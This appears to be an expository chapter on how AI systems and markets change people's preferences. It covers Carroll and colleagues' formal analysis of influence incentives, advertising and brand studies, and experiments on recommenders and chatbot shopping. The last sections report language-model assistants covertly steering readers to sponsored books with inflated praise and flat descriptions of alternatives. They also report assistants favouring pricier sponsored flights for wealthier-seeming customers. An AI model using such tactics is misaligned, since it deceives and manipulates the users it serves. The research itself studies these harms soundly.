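This is the expected total reward over a *horizon* of H steps, where a person in state θ evaluates every step, including those at which she is in another state. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. If such a policy exists, the system can follow it, and it doesn't matter which version of the person one asks. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how to weigh the different versions' evaluations.

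Carroll and colleagues argue that one cannot avoid this decision by treating θ as part of the state of the world and using a single reward function that takes it into account, because such a function still has to evaluate each step from somebody's point of view. The most obvious choice is the person's point of view at that moment, but this is a substantive choice with consequences of its own.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

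In the main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he will be a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he will have his original outlook. He scores the system's actions as follows.

| Bob's outlook | System shows him conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
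| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the Bob who believes them wants the system to always show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, which scores each step by what Bob thinks at that step. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning does roughly this when it counts clicks as they arrive. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob still has his original outlook, and each later one scores +100. Influencing Bob at every step earns −100 + 100(H − 1) over H steps, while doing nothing earns 10H.

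| Steps | Always influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over more than two steps, the system will always turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

Defending this result on the grounds that Bob ends up much more satisfied assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other. Carroll and colleagues give another example in which the same assumption leads the system to overrule both versions of a person. In her starting state, she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After influence, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction in both states. Yet over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing her nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. A system that maximises real-time reward will influence her only because she scores everything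 higher afterwards.

### Locking in the starting point

One way to protect Bob is to evaluate every step with his initial reward function. If he starts with his original outlook, the system does nothing, however long the horizon. Developers may adopt this objective unintentionally when they learn a reward model from people and then train a system against it for a long time.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, it will go on showing him conspiracy theories. If he changed his mind, the system would change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Learning his reward function again later may not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if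 he would otherwise have come to question them.

A target fixed by an initial measurement can still depend on a commercial system if the system influenced the person before the measurement. If a streaming service measures the viewer's preferences after two months of crime drama and then holds them fixed, it no longer gains by changing them, but it has locked in a preference that its own home screen may have helped to form. A target based on the twenty films she listed before subscribing avoids that problem, though another company may already have shaped her taste.

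Optimizing for initial reward can even lead a system to move someone away from his starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and score it at −10 per step. Because his initial reward function values being a poet so highly, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he is. The change in his preferences is only a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

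### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time and initial reward. Several of these objectives use the person's *natural reward evolution*, which is how her reward function would have changed if the system had always done nothing. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from this natural evolution.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does with Bob | How the objective fails |
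|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influences him if there are more than two steps | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Influences him, even with one step | Ignores everyone the person was before the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps him in whichever outlook he started with | Locks in early preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
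| Natural shifts reward | That of the person she would have become without the system | Does nothing | Can't aim at anything better than her natural path, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter her natural path | Does nothing | Forbids good influence too, and often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Does nothing to the original Bob, but keeps feeding a conspiracy theorist | Permits influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
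| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state a designer has chosen | Depends on the designer's choice | Needs a justification for the choice, and may still move the person away from that state |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state she could reach, each with a veto | Does nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Some of these objectives are similar to methods already in use. Carroll and colleagues consider the 2022 penalty similar to natural shifts reward. They compare the standard way of training language models on human ratings to final reward, because the rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled her.

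ParetoUD is their own proposal. Its name combines Pareto efficiency, a standard idea in economics, with "unambiguous desirability". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as a person in state θ evaluates it. Among such policies, the system picks one that no other can improve on for one θ without making it worse for another. This allows some influence. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could encourage either choice. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career.

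Like Bernheim and Rangel's standard for choices, ParetoUD gives little guidance when a person's selves disagree, which is when guidance is most needed. It also gives a veto to every self the system could produce, including those that only manipulation would bring about. A lesson in checking sources might help Bob, but the system couldn't offer it if the conspiracy theorist he might become would object, even if he never becomes one.

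The proposals that compare a system with inaction also need to define inaction. This is easy for an assistant that can stay silent, but a feed has to show something in some order, and a random order, a chronological one and a list of the most popular items would each affect users differently. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

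### Why the horizon is an imperfect control

Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the system's horizon discourages some kinds of influence but can encourage others. In Bob's case, a shorter horizon could remove the incentive, because influencing him benefits the system only from the third step.

With a short horizon, a system can't learn strategies that take many steps, such as building up a compulsive habit. It also has less time to make up the reward it loses when people initially dislike an influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about longer horizons in a simple case with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way to reverse the influence. Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after influencing the person than any policy can earn without influencing her. Then a system that maximises real-time reward will influence her once the horizon is long enough.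 The initial loss doesn't prevent this, because its effect on the average reward shrinks as the horizon grows.

A longer horizon can help a system avoid clickbait. A misleading headline earns a click immediately but makes the reader trust the feed less afterwards. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose that headline, while one with a longer horizon can take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a horizon long enough to remove clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn how to form addictive habits in users.

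The best horizon may not lie at either extreme. In one of their constructed examples, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gains 1 point a step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 points and doing nothing totals 5. Over six steps, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead until the sixteenth step, when it falls behind by 15 to 16. A designer who shortened the horizon from twenty steps to ten would therefore create an incentive to influence.

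It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video according to how long it expected the viewer's whole session to last. Such a system appears short-sighted because it makes no plan beyond the next video. But the company repeatedly trains it on sessions that its own recommendations helped to shape. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle converges on the same policy as explicit long-term planning. A system can therefore have long-term influence incentives even if its engineers sincerely believe it is short-sighted.

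### The same numbers in a different story

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise, which will energise her, or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who object to what the system does to Bob would approve of a trainer that nudges Diana.

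If both judgments are right, no objective based only on the mathematics can give the right answer in both cases, because it has to treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues recognise that the judgment about Diana is disputable, since a trainer that ignores her wishes when she is tired may be paternalistic. The argument holds as long as two cases with the same numbers could deserve different answers.

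The numbers are arguably unrealistic, because hardly anyone would mind a nudge to exercise as much as Bob minds becoming a conspiracy theorist. If the tired Diana scored a nudge at −5, her case would differ from Bob's, and real-time reward would favour nudging after two steps instead of three. But her tired and energised selves would still disagree about every nudge, so her case would remain normatively ambiguous. A learning method could also still return the same numbers for Diana and Bob, since different people's scores need not share a scale.

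A more serious objection is that the stories contain morally relevant facts that the model leaves out. Suppose the trainer gets Diana off the couch by telling her, falsely, that she has a heart condition. Her scores could stay the same, but the nudge would now be manipulative. Or suppose Bob's "conspiracy theory" is a well-documented account of a real cover-up, which he had dismissed without reading the evidence. His original outlook would then deserve less weight. These changes to how the influence works and whether the resulting belief is true reverse the usual verdicts. Colburn's test for covert influence and Dworkin's test of endorsement also require this kind of information, which Bob's four numbers do not contain.

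A richer model could include some of it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another, so that Bob could object directly to becoming a conspiracy theorist. This would record more of what he thinks, but Bob might well approve of the change once he had become one. Somebody would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later Bob's approval counts, which is the regress that Friedman's example raised for endorsement. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that designers could identify and elicit everything relevant in an open-ended setting such as social media.

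The formalism can make the requirement of independence precise. Given an objective and an account of how people change, a designer can calculate whether the system gains by changing them. But the formalism can't supply authority, because no element of the tuple specifies which cognitive state is entitled to judge the others. Better data wouldn't fill this gap, since Carroll and colleagues find the ambiguity even when they assume that the designer knows every reward function and exactly how each one changes. A 2026 proposal addresses the same problem by considering the trajectory of a person's preferences as well as her preferences at any one moment, but it also needs a standard for telling a good trajectory from a bad one.

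## Studies of brands, advertising and market exposure

Economists have studied whether markets change real people's tastes and sympathies. Their research on tastes has mostly looked at groceries, because good sales records exist and rival brands are often almost identical. They have studied sympathies using bargaining games, folktales and laboratory markets.

### Shoppers who move to another state

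A shopper may buy a brand because local shops promote it now or because she has grown used to it. Studying people who move helps separate the two reasons, since a move changes where they shop but not what they bought before. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied Americans who had moved and concluded that brand preferences explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

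In the 2010 working paper, Bronnenberg and colleagues matched the purchases of 38,098 households in 238 product categories with a survey of where people had lived. For each category, they calculated the best-selling brand's share of the combined purchases of the top two brands. This share averaged 63% but varied considerably between states.

Suppose the leading coffee has a 50% share in the state where a woman grew up and 70% in the state she moves to. Movers close about 60% of such a gap at once, so she would soon buy the leading coffee about 62% of the time. The rest of the gap closes slowly, and after 25 years she would have reached about 66%. Even after 50 years, movers differ measurably from people who have always lived in the state. People who moved after the age of 25 also converge, so childhood does not fix brand preferences permanently.

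Bronnenberg and colleagues checked whether movers had unusual tastes all along. The 115 households that moved during the last year of the purchase data had bought much the same brands as their old neighbours until they left. The study also examined 52 pairs of brands launched since 1955. People who moved before either brand in a pair existed can't have grown used to one of them in their old state, and they bought much the same as lifelong locals.

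The immediate jump comes mainly from a change in options, because the mover finds different prices, displays and shelves. The slower change comes from the shopper, since she and her new neighbours use the same shops. Her preferences may be changing, or her beliefs. Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preferences" as shorthand for willingness to pay, which includes what people have learned about quality, and they can't fully separate habit from learning, past advertising or the example of other people. Past experience matters more in heavily advertised categories and in those consumed socially, such as beer, but it also matters a good deal in categories with little advertising.

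### What television advertising adds to sales

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) found that television advertising had small effects on sales, which may be surprising if attachments to brands last for decades. The study combined sales from 12,671 American stores between 2010 and 2014 with records of the television adverts people saw in each local market, and estimated the effect separately for 288 large brands.

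They measure elasticity, the percentage by which total present and future sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. In their model, doubling a median brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews of published research had found an average above 0.15. A set of experiments from the 1980s that randomly varied the adverts households received had found an average of 0.05 for established products.

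Firms advertise more where and when their products already sell well, which makes adverts look more effective than they are. To correct for this, Shapiro and colleagues removed lasting differences between stores, seasonal patterns and national changes from month to month. Much of the remaining variation in advertising comes from the way stations sell airtime, often in bulk and long in advance, so advertisers can't time their adverts precisely. Without the correction, the median elasticity was 0.030, about twice as high as with it. Comparing shoppers on either side of the borders between television markets gave almost the same estimate as the correction did.

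Most of this advertising lost money. If manufacturers earn a margin of 30%, the median brand lost about 88 cents of every dollar it spent on a typical week's adverts. Only about a third of brands seem to have done better than if they had not advertised at all. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers overestimate the effect of advertising or fear for their jobs if they admit that it is small. Galbraith inferred from large advertising budgets that advertising creates wants, but this inference looks weak because brands can spend heavily on adverts that sell little.

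Sales figures can't show whether an advert reminded people of a product, changed their beliefs about it or changed how they ranked it against others. But the elasticity includes all three effects, so if a typical brand's extra advertising shifted preferences in a way that affected purchases within a year, that shift was probably small too.

### How both results can hold

Bronnenberg and colleagues study lasting regional differences in brands' sales, which Shapiro and colleagues remove before estimating the effect of adverts. If decades of advertising had made a brand the favourite in Chicago, Shapiro and colleagues would treat its higher sales there as a permanent feature of Chicago's stores, so their estimate would leave out that effect of advertising.

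Effects that are too small to notice in one year can also build up. In the model that Bronnenberg and colleagues fitted to their data, a price cut immediately raises a brand's share from 50% to about 56%. If the brand restores its old price after a year, its share falls back to 50.1%, and a study that followed sales for a few more months would probably detect nothing. If the price stays low for decades, the share approaches 60%. Shapiro and colleagues count an advert's effects for 52 weeks, so they would miss most of such a gradual influence. Most of the brands they study are also well established, and they warn that new products may respond differently.

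Brand attachments don't have to come from advertising. A shopper who has bought one brand of ketchup for thirty years has far more experience of the ketchup than of its adverts.

Entering a market first can matter more than being persuasive. Bronnenberg and colleagues simulated two brands that were identical except that one entered the market five years earlier. To catch up, the later brand would need 60% of the shelf space for just over a decade. Hayek expected rivals to offset one another's influence, but in this simulation the later brand does so only slowly and at considerable expense. A system that learned from the shoppers' purchases would also favour the older brand, even if shoppers with no history with either brand would like both equally.

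### Fairness towards strangers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran bargaining games in diverse populations around the world to study whether markets affect how people treat strangers. They began with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

Societies more integrated into markets tended to show more concern for fairness, but *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) points out that this evidence is correlational. A generous offer in the ultimatum game is also ambiguous. A player who offers a stranger $5 of $10 may care about him, or may expect him to refuse $2. Trade could have changed which split she prefers, what she believes strangers will accept, or only her habits in dealings that involve money.

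Comparing people in the same village removes many differences between societies. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) quotes a study that gave 543 people in 13 Greenlandic villages chances to break a rule. Some residents of these villages take part in the market much more than others. Those who took part behaved more morally towards anonymous people and applied much the same standard to everyone, while those who did not take part behaved more morally when their actions affected fellow villagers. Income, childhood background, kinship and religion did not explain the difference.

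Because the other person was anonymous, the Greenland result is better evidence of a difference in rankings than an offer that someone can refuse would be. But the villagers weren't assigned to the market at random, so people who already treated strangers well may have been more willing to trade with them, or more successful at it.

The quality of trade may matter as well as the quantity, and a measure of how much people trade does not distinguish honest sales from swindles. *The humanizing effect of market interaction* (Harris, Myers and Kaiser, 2023) starts from the finding that good contact with another group tends to lead people to include its members in their moral concern, and bad contact to exclude them.

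### Markets in old stories

In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) looked for a longer-term effect of market exposure in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He measured the importance of markets by how many of 30 concepts, such as "trade", "money" and "profit", appear in a society's tales. He measured universalism by how often the tales mention concepts like "justice" and "fairness" relative to concepts like "family", "homeland" and "obedience". He also measured trust, helpfulness and moral emotions such as guilt.

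Societies with one standard deviation more market exposure scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on universalism, trust and moral emotions, and about 0.3 higher on helpfulness. The pattern also held among societies less than 100 kilometres apart. Education, by contrast, was associated with less universalism, which suggests that market exposure isn't just a proxy for modernisation.

Universalist societies might have been more willing to trade in the first place. Enke therefore repeated the analysis using only the differences in market exposure predicted by a society's distance to historical trade routes and the ecological diversity of its homeland. Ecological diversity encourages trade because neighbours produce different goods, and people are unlikely to have settled in a diverse area because of their morals. The estimates for universalism rose to between 1.3 and 1.8. Noise in the folklore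 data may have hidden part of the effect in the simpler analysis, but trade routes may also have brought new religions and laws that changed people's morals directly. For trust, the estimate with the most controls was 0.25 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Enke calls his causal evidence tentative. He observes the values expressed in stories, and his word counts can't distinguish a tale that praises generosity from one that mocks it. If the stories do reflect what people cared about, the rankings changed over generations, possibly without any individual changing.

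### The price of a mouse

*Morals and Markets* (Armin Falk and Nora Szech, 2013) is the best-known evidence that markets corrupt. Falk and Szech showed participants in Bonn a video of mice being gassed, then offered them money in exchange for the death of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved.

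In one condition of an experiment by Falk and Szech, each person chose once between €10 and the life of a mouse, and 46% took the money. In another, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. Falk and Szech found little difference between individual and market decisions for morally neutral goods, and concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values.

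Bartling and colleagues noticed that the two conditions also differed in the number of rounds. They ran a similar experiment in Zurich with a different harm. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some participants decided alone how much they would need to be paid, while others bargained in pairs. In each group, some played once and others played ten times. In a separate survey, 61 of 62 people expected most others to call taking the money socially inappropriate.

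The table gives the share of participants willing to accept 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Comparing the top left figure with 74.5% reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But with the number of rounds held constant, the market makes no statistically significant difference, while repetition does. Part of the effect of repetition arises because Falk and Szech classified sellers by their lowest price, and a seller whose price varies has ten chances to name a low one.

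The people who decided alone for ten rounds illustrate this. About 40% of them named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to take 10 francs than people who decided once. Of the 57 whose prices varied, 51 would have taken 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 24 in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a good deed in one round may give people an excuse not to do one in another. The overall shares stayed fairly steady across the ten rounds, so participants didn't gradually become more callous. A change in how they expressed their moral concern explains their choices better than a lasting change in how they ranked money and other people's welfare. But the higher median prices for a single round show that the scoring rule isn't the whole explanation.

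Others who accept that people behave worse in markets think this is because markets spread responsibility. Two people who strike a bargain can each blame the other. In a large market, a trader can also tell himself that if he refuses, someone else will make the sale. The Zurich results count against the first explanation, because in a single round pairs were no more willing than individuals to forgo the donation. They don't test the second, because either member of a pair could secure the donation by refusing to trade. A trader who believes someone else would make the sale doesn't have to care less about the victim to go ahead. The market has changed his options if he is right, since he can no longer prevent the harm, and his beliefs if he is wrong.

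### Does commerce civilise or corrupt?

Bartling and colleagues stress that their results do not rule out that markets can erode moral values. An hour in a laboratory can't reproduce a career in sales, and two people dividing 20 francs may have little in common with a stock exchange. The most famous evidence for the corruption thesis no longer supports it, but researchers have not yet tested the version that most worried its proponents, in which years of buying and selling change a person's character.

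The civilising thesis has more support, especially from the Greenland villages and Enke's study of folklore. But these studies link markets to equal treatment of strangers and kin, which is an improvement only if people ought to treat them equally. A villager who thinks he owes more to his neighbours could conclude from the same results that trade had weakened his community. Smith expected commerce to loosen ties between distant relatives while creating new ones, and both sides could accept that description and still disagree about whether the change is good.

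Researchers could run a better test by giving randomly chosen villagers stalls at a distant market. Several years later, they could check how the stallholders treated strangers when acting anonymously, and whether they still lent money to their cousins. If the stallholders had become fairer to strangers and less generous to their cousins, commerce would have changed their sympathies in a way that supported both Montesquieu and his critics.

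## Experiments on recommendations and AI-assisted shopping

A single recommendation is much easier to study than decades of advertising, because an experimenter can randomly assign what each person sees. Researchers have done this with songs, television programmes, jokes and, most recently, books that a chatbot tried to sell.

### Download counts and false predictions

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where about 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

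The site assigned visitors to worlds at random, so tastes were much the same in all eight. When people could see the counts, the hits were bigger and differed from world to world, so downloads did not depend only on taste. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but how the rest would do was hard to predict. One song that ranked 26th without counts came first in one world and 40th in another.

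A system that learned from the downloads in one world would infer that visitors to that world had tastes that people in the other worlds don't seem to share. But the visitors' tastes needn't have changed. They may have tried a song they would otherwise have skipped, or believed that it was good, because its download count was high.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) tested whether the predicted rating a recommender shows users affects the ratings they give. In laboratory experiments, people rated television programmes and jokes just after watching or reading them. They also saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, which the experimenters had raised or lowered. People's own ratings moved towards the false prediction, and larger distortions moved them further. The effect was weaker when people had reason to think the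 system was unreliable.

These people had just experienced what they were rating, so they weren't relying on the prediction for lack of other information. But a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that they enjoyed it more. Someone who gives a programme four stars instead of three may have enjoyed it just as much and picked a different number.

A service that learns from ratings influenced by its predictions is partly learning from those predictions. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and that seeing one moves her rating 30% of the way towards it. If the service predicts 5, she gives the film 3.6. The service was wrong by 2 stars but records an error of only 1.4, so it looks more accurate than it is.

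An accidental error of this kind fades. If the service now predicts 3.6 for similar viewers, they will give the film about 3.2, and later ratings will approach 3. But if the service deliberately displays one star more than the latest average for films it owns, and keeps doing so, viewers' ratings will settle at about 3.4 and the displayed figure at about 4.4. The company could then cite those ratings as evidence that its customers like its films. To find out what viewers think without its influence, it would have to collect some ratings without showing a prediction.

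### A chatbot that sells books

A chatbot can argue for a product, unlike a download count or a predicted rating. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much difference this makes. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose an e-book to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 real titles from lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on Goodreads, a website for readers. The software randomly chose which fifth of the books each person saw would count as sponsored.

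Participants shopped in one of five conditions:

- **Search with placement.** A search engine put the sponsored books at the top of each page without labelling them.
- **Chat with placement.** An assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Chat with persuasion.** The assistant wrote its own descriptions, under instructions to steer people strongly towards the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship.
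- **Persuasion with labels.** The assistant still tried to persuade, but participants received a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The assistant had instructions to persuade so subtly that participants would notice no bias.

Each chat participant talked to one of five models that were among the strongest available in early 2026: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

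After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Finally, the experimenters explained the purpose of the study, revealed which books were sponsored, and let participants choose again between the book and the dollar.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation |
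|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Without promotion, about 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Placing sponsored books first raised this figure only slightly, and the difference between search and chat was not statistically significant. Persuasion raised it far more with every model. In the ordinary persuasion condition, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, though the differences between models were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

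The software chose which books to sponsor at random, so sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, and any extra value a system inferred for them from participants' choices would be an error. In the persuasion condition, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, and the other four books in each set of five shared the remaining 38.8%, or 9.7% each. Under the usual model of noisy choice with β = 1, a system would infer that the sponsored book was worth ln(61.2/9.7), or about 1.8 points, more to readers than each of the others. For search with placement, the same calculation gives an error of only about 0.14 points.

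A company that knew which books it had promoted could estimate this error and subtract it, as recommender systems already do for an item's position on the screen. This is easy when sponsorship is random, but it would be harder in a real shop, where advertisers choose which products to promote and the assistant adapts its pitch to each customer.

### How the assistants persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues had three other language models classify the persuasive techniques in every conversation, and checked a sample against human judgments. Outright false claims were rare, but nearly all descriptions of sponsored books used superlatives or emotional language that the catalogue didn't justify. Assistants also often told participants that a sponsored book suited their tastes.

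The assistants also talked down the other books by adding caveats, such as a warning about slow pacing, or by describing them so flatly that there was little reason to want them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Participants were most likely to choose the sponsored book in conversations where the assistant hedged more about the alternatives or described them more flatly. This is only a correlation, because the assistants chose their own techniques and may have adapted them to readers who were easier to persuade.

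It does suggest that the assistants mostly changed what people believed about the books. A reader who wants a fast-paced thriller, and hears that four of the five on offer are slow, can switch to the fifth without any change in taste. The experimenters also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which made such beliefs harder to correct than they would be for an ordinary customer, who could read reviews first.

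### Why labels did little

The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as favoured that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The scores are low mainly because few people noticed any. In the ordinary persuasion condition, only 22.3% reported bias, but they were correct for about 80% of the books they named. With concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, not significantly more than the 11.7% who did so after using the search engine.

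Even with a warning and labels on the screen, only 39.9% reported bias. Some of the others may have seen the labels but not considered a disclosed promotion a bias, so the figure probably understates how many knew about the sponsorship. But knowing about it seems to have protected few of them, since 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

The labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 15 points. Salvi and colleagues tested the labels in February, a few weeks after ordinary persuasion, so the two groups were not randomised at the same time. Still, even a reduction of 15 points would have left the assistant far more influential than the search engine.

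A sponsorship label shows which product someone paid to promote, but it doesn't correct a misleading comparison. A shopper who discounts the assistant's praise for a sponsored thriller may still believe what it told her about the other four books. In some conversations, the assistant presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Concealment made the assistants harder to detect but less persuasive. They used fewer caveats and described the other books more fully. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, which is still twice the share expected by chance.

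### Did people stand by their choices?

Participants whom the assistant had tried to persuade were about as likely to keep their book as those who had used the search engine. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people were genuinely convinced. They argue that if the assistant had only pressured people into choosing books they didn't want, those people would have been more willing to take the dollar instead.

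A less flattering explanation is that the books may have been such close substitutes that it hardly mattered which one a reader got. The assistant searched the catalogue for the five closest matches to each request, all from lists of readers' favourites, and the software sponsored one of the five at random. If a chatbot persuades someone who wants a gothic mystery to choose one well-liked gothic mystery over another, she has little reason to give it up for a dollar.

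Participants' ratings of their choices fit this explanation at least as well. They should have been more confident that their book suited them if persuasion had created real enthusiasm, and less confident if it had led them to worse books. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.79 with persuasion and 3.85 with search, not a significant difference. The two groups also rated themselves about equally likely to read their book within a month.

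The choice between book and dollar is also a weak measure of how much people valued their books. When the experimenters offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the money, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Most participants seem to have valued their book at less than $2, so few of them could have lost much by choosing the wrong one. A reader who valued the sponsored book at $1.10 would keep it over the dollar and count as satisfied, even if she would have valued her own first choice at $1.90.

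Averages could also hide some dissatisfaction. Persuasion led about 39 more participants in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than search did. Within the margin of error, the overall share who kept their book could have been up to 4.7 points lower with persuasion than with search. If the people the assistant redirected accounted for that entire drop, they would have been about 12 points less likely to keep their book. The same calculation comparing persuasion with chat placement gives a possible drop of only about 5 points.

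However, the books can't have been perfect substitutes. Readers with no preference among the five might have taken the one at the front, but placement alone had little effect. Readers seem to have had some preferences, which the assistant's arguments then outweighed. The persuaded readers may have been convinced, or they may just not have minded much which book they got. The evidence fits both explanations, but the second needs fewer assumptions.

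After the experimenters explained the study, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in chat with placement and by 1.2 points in search. The fall is larger as a share of those who had kept their book, since only they could switch to the dollar. In the ordinary persuasion condition, about 152 participants had kept their book, and 26 of them (17%) now took the dollar. Five others switched from the dollar to the book.

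This resembles Colburn's test for covert influence, a test of whether a preference survives once the person knows what caused it. The preference survived for most of those who had kept their book. But they could choose only between that book and a dollar. Someone who now wished she had taken one of the other four could not get it, and keeping the book she had was still better than nothing.

A stronger test would offer participants the same five books again after the explanation, with neutral descriptions. If most still chose the sponsored book, that would be good evidence of conviction. If the share choosing it fell back towards 20%, the assistant would have only made the book look better briefly. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a sponsored book that fits the reader's request badly, so that following the assistant's advice would leave the reader worse off.

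### Assistants with a sponsor and a dearer flight

In the book experiment, the assistants were told to persuade, and participants did not pay for their books. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied whether assistants favour a sponsor's more expensive product under a weaker instruction. They asked 23 language models to act as a flight-booking assistant. The instructions encouraged, but did not require, each model to favour certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one from another airline, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much.

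Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the study with twelve models. Ten were open-weight models that had not been tested before in this setup. The other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were in the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the two OpenAI models in 53.0%. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed richer, the same pattern as in the original study.

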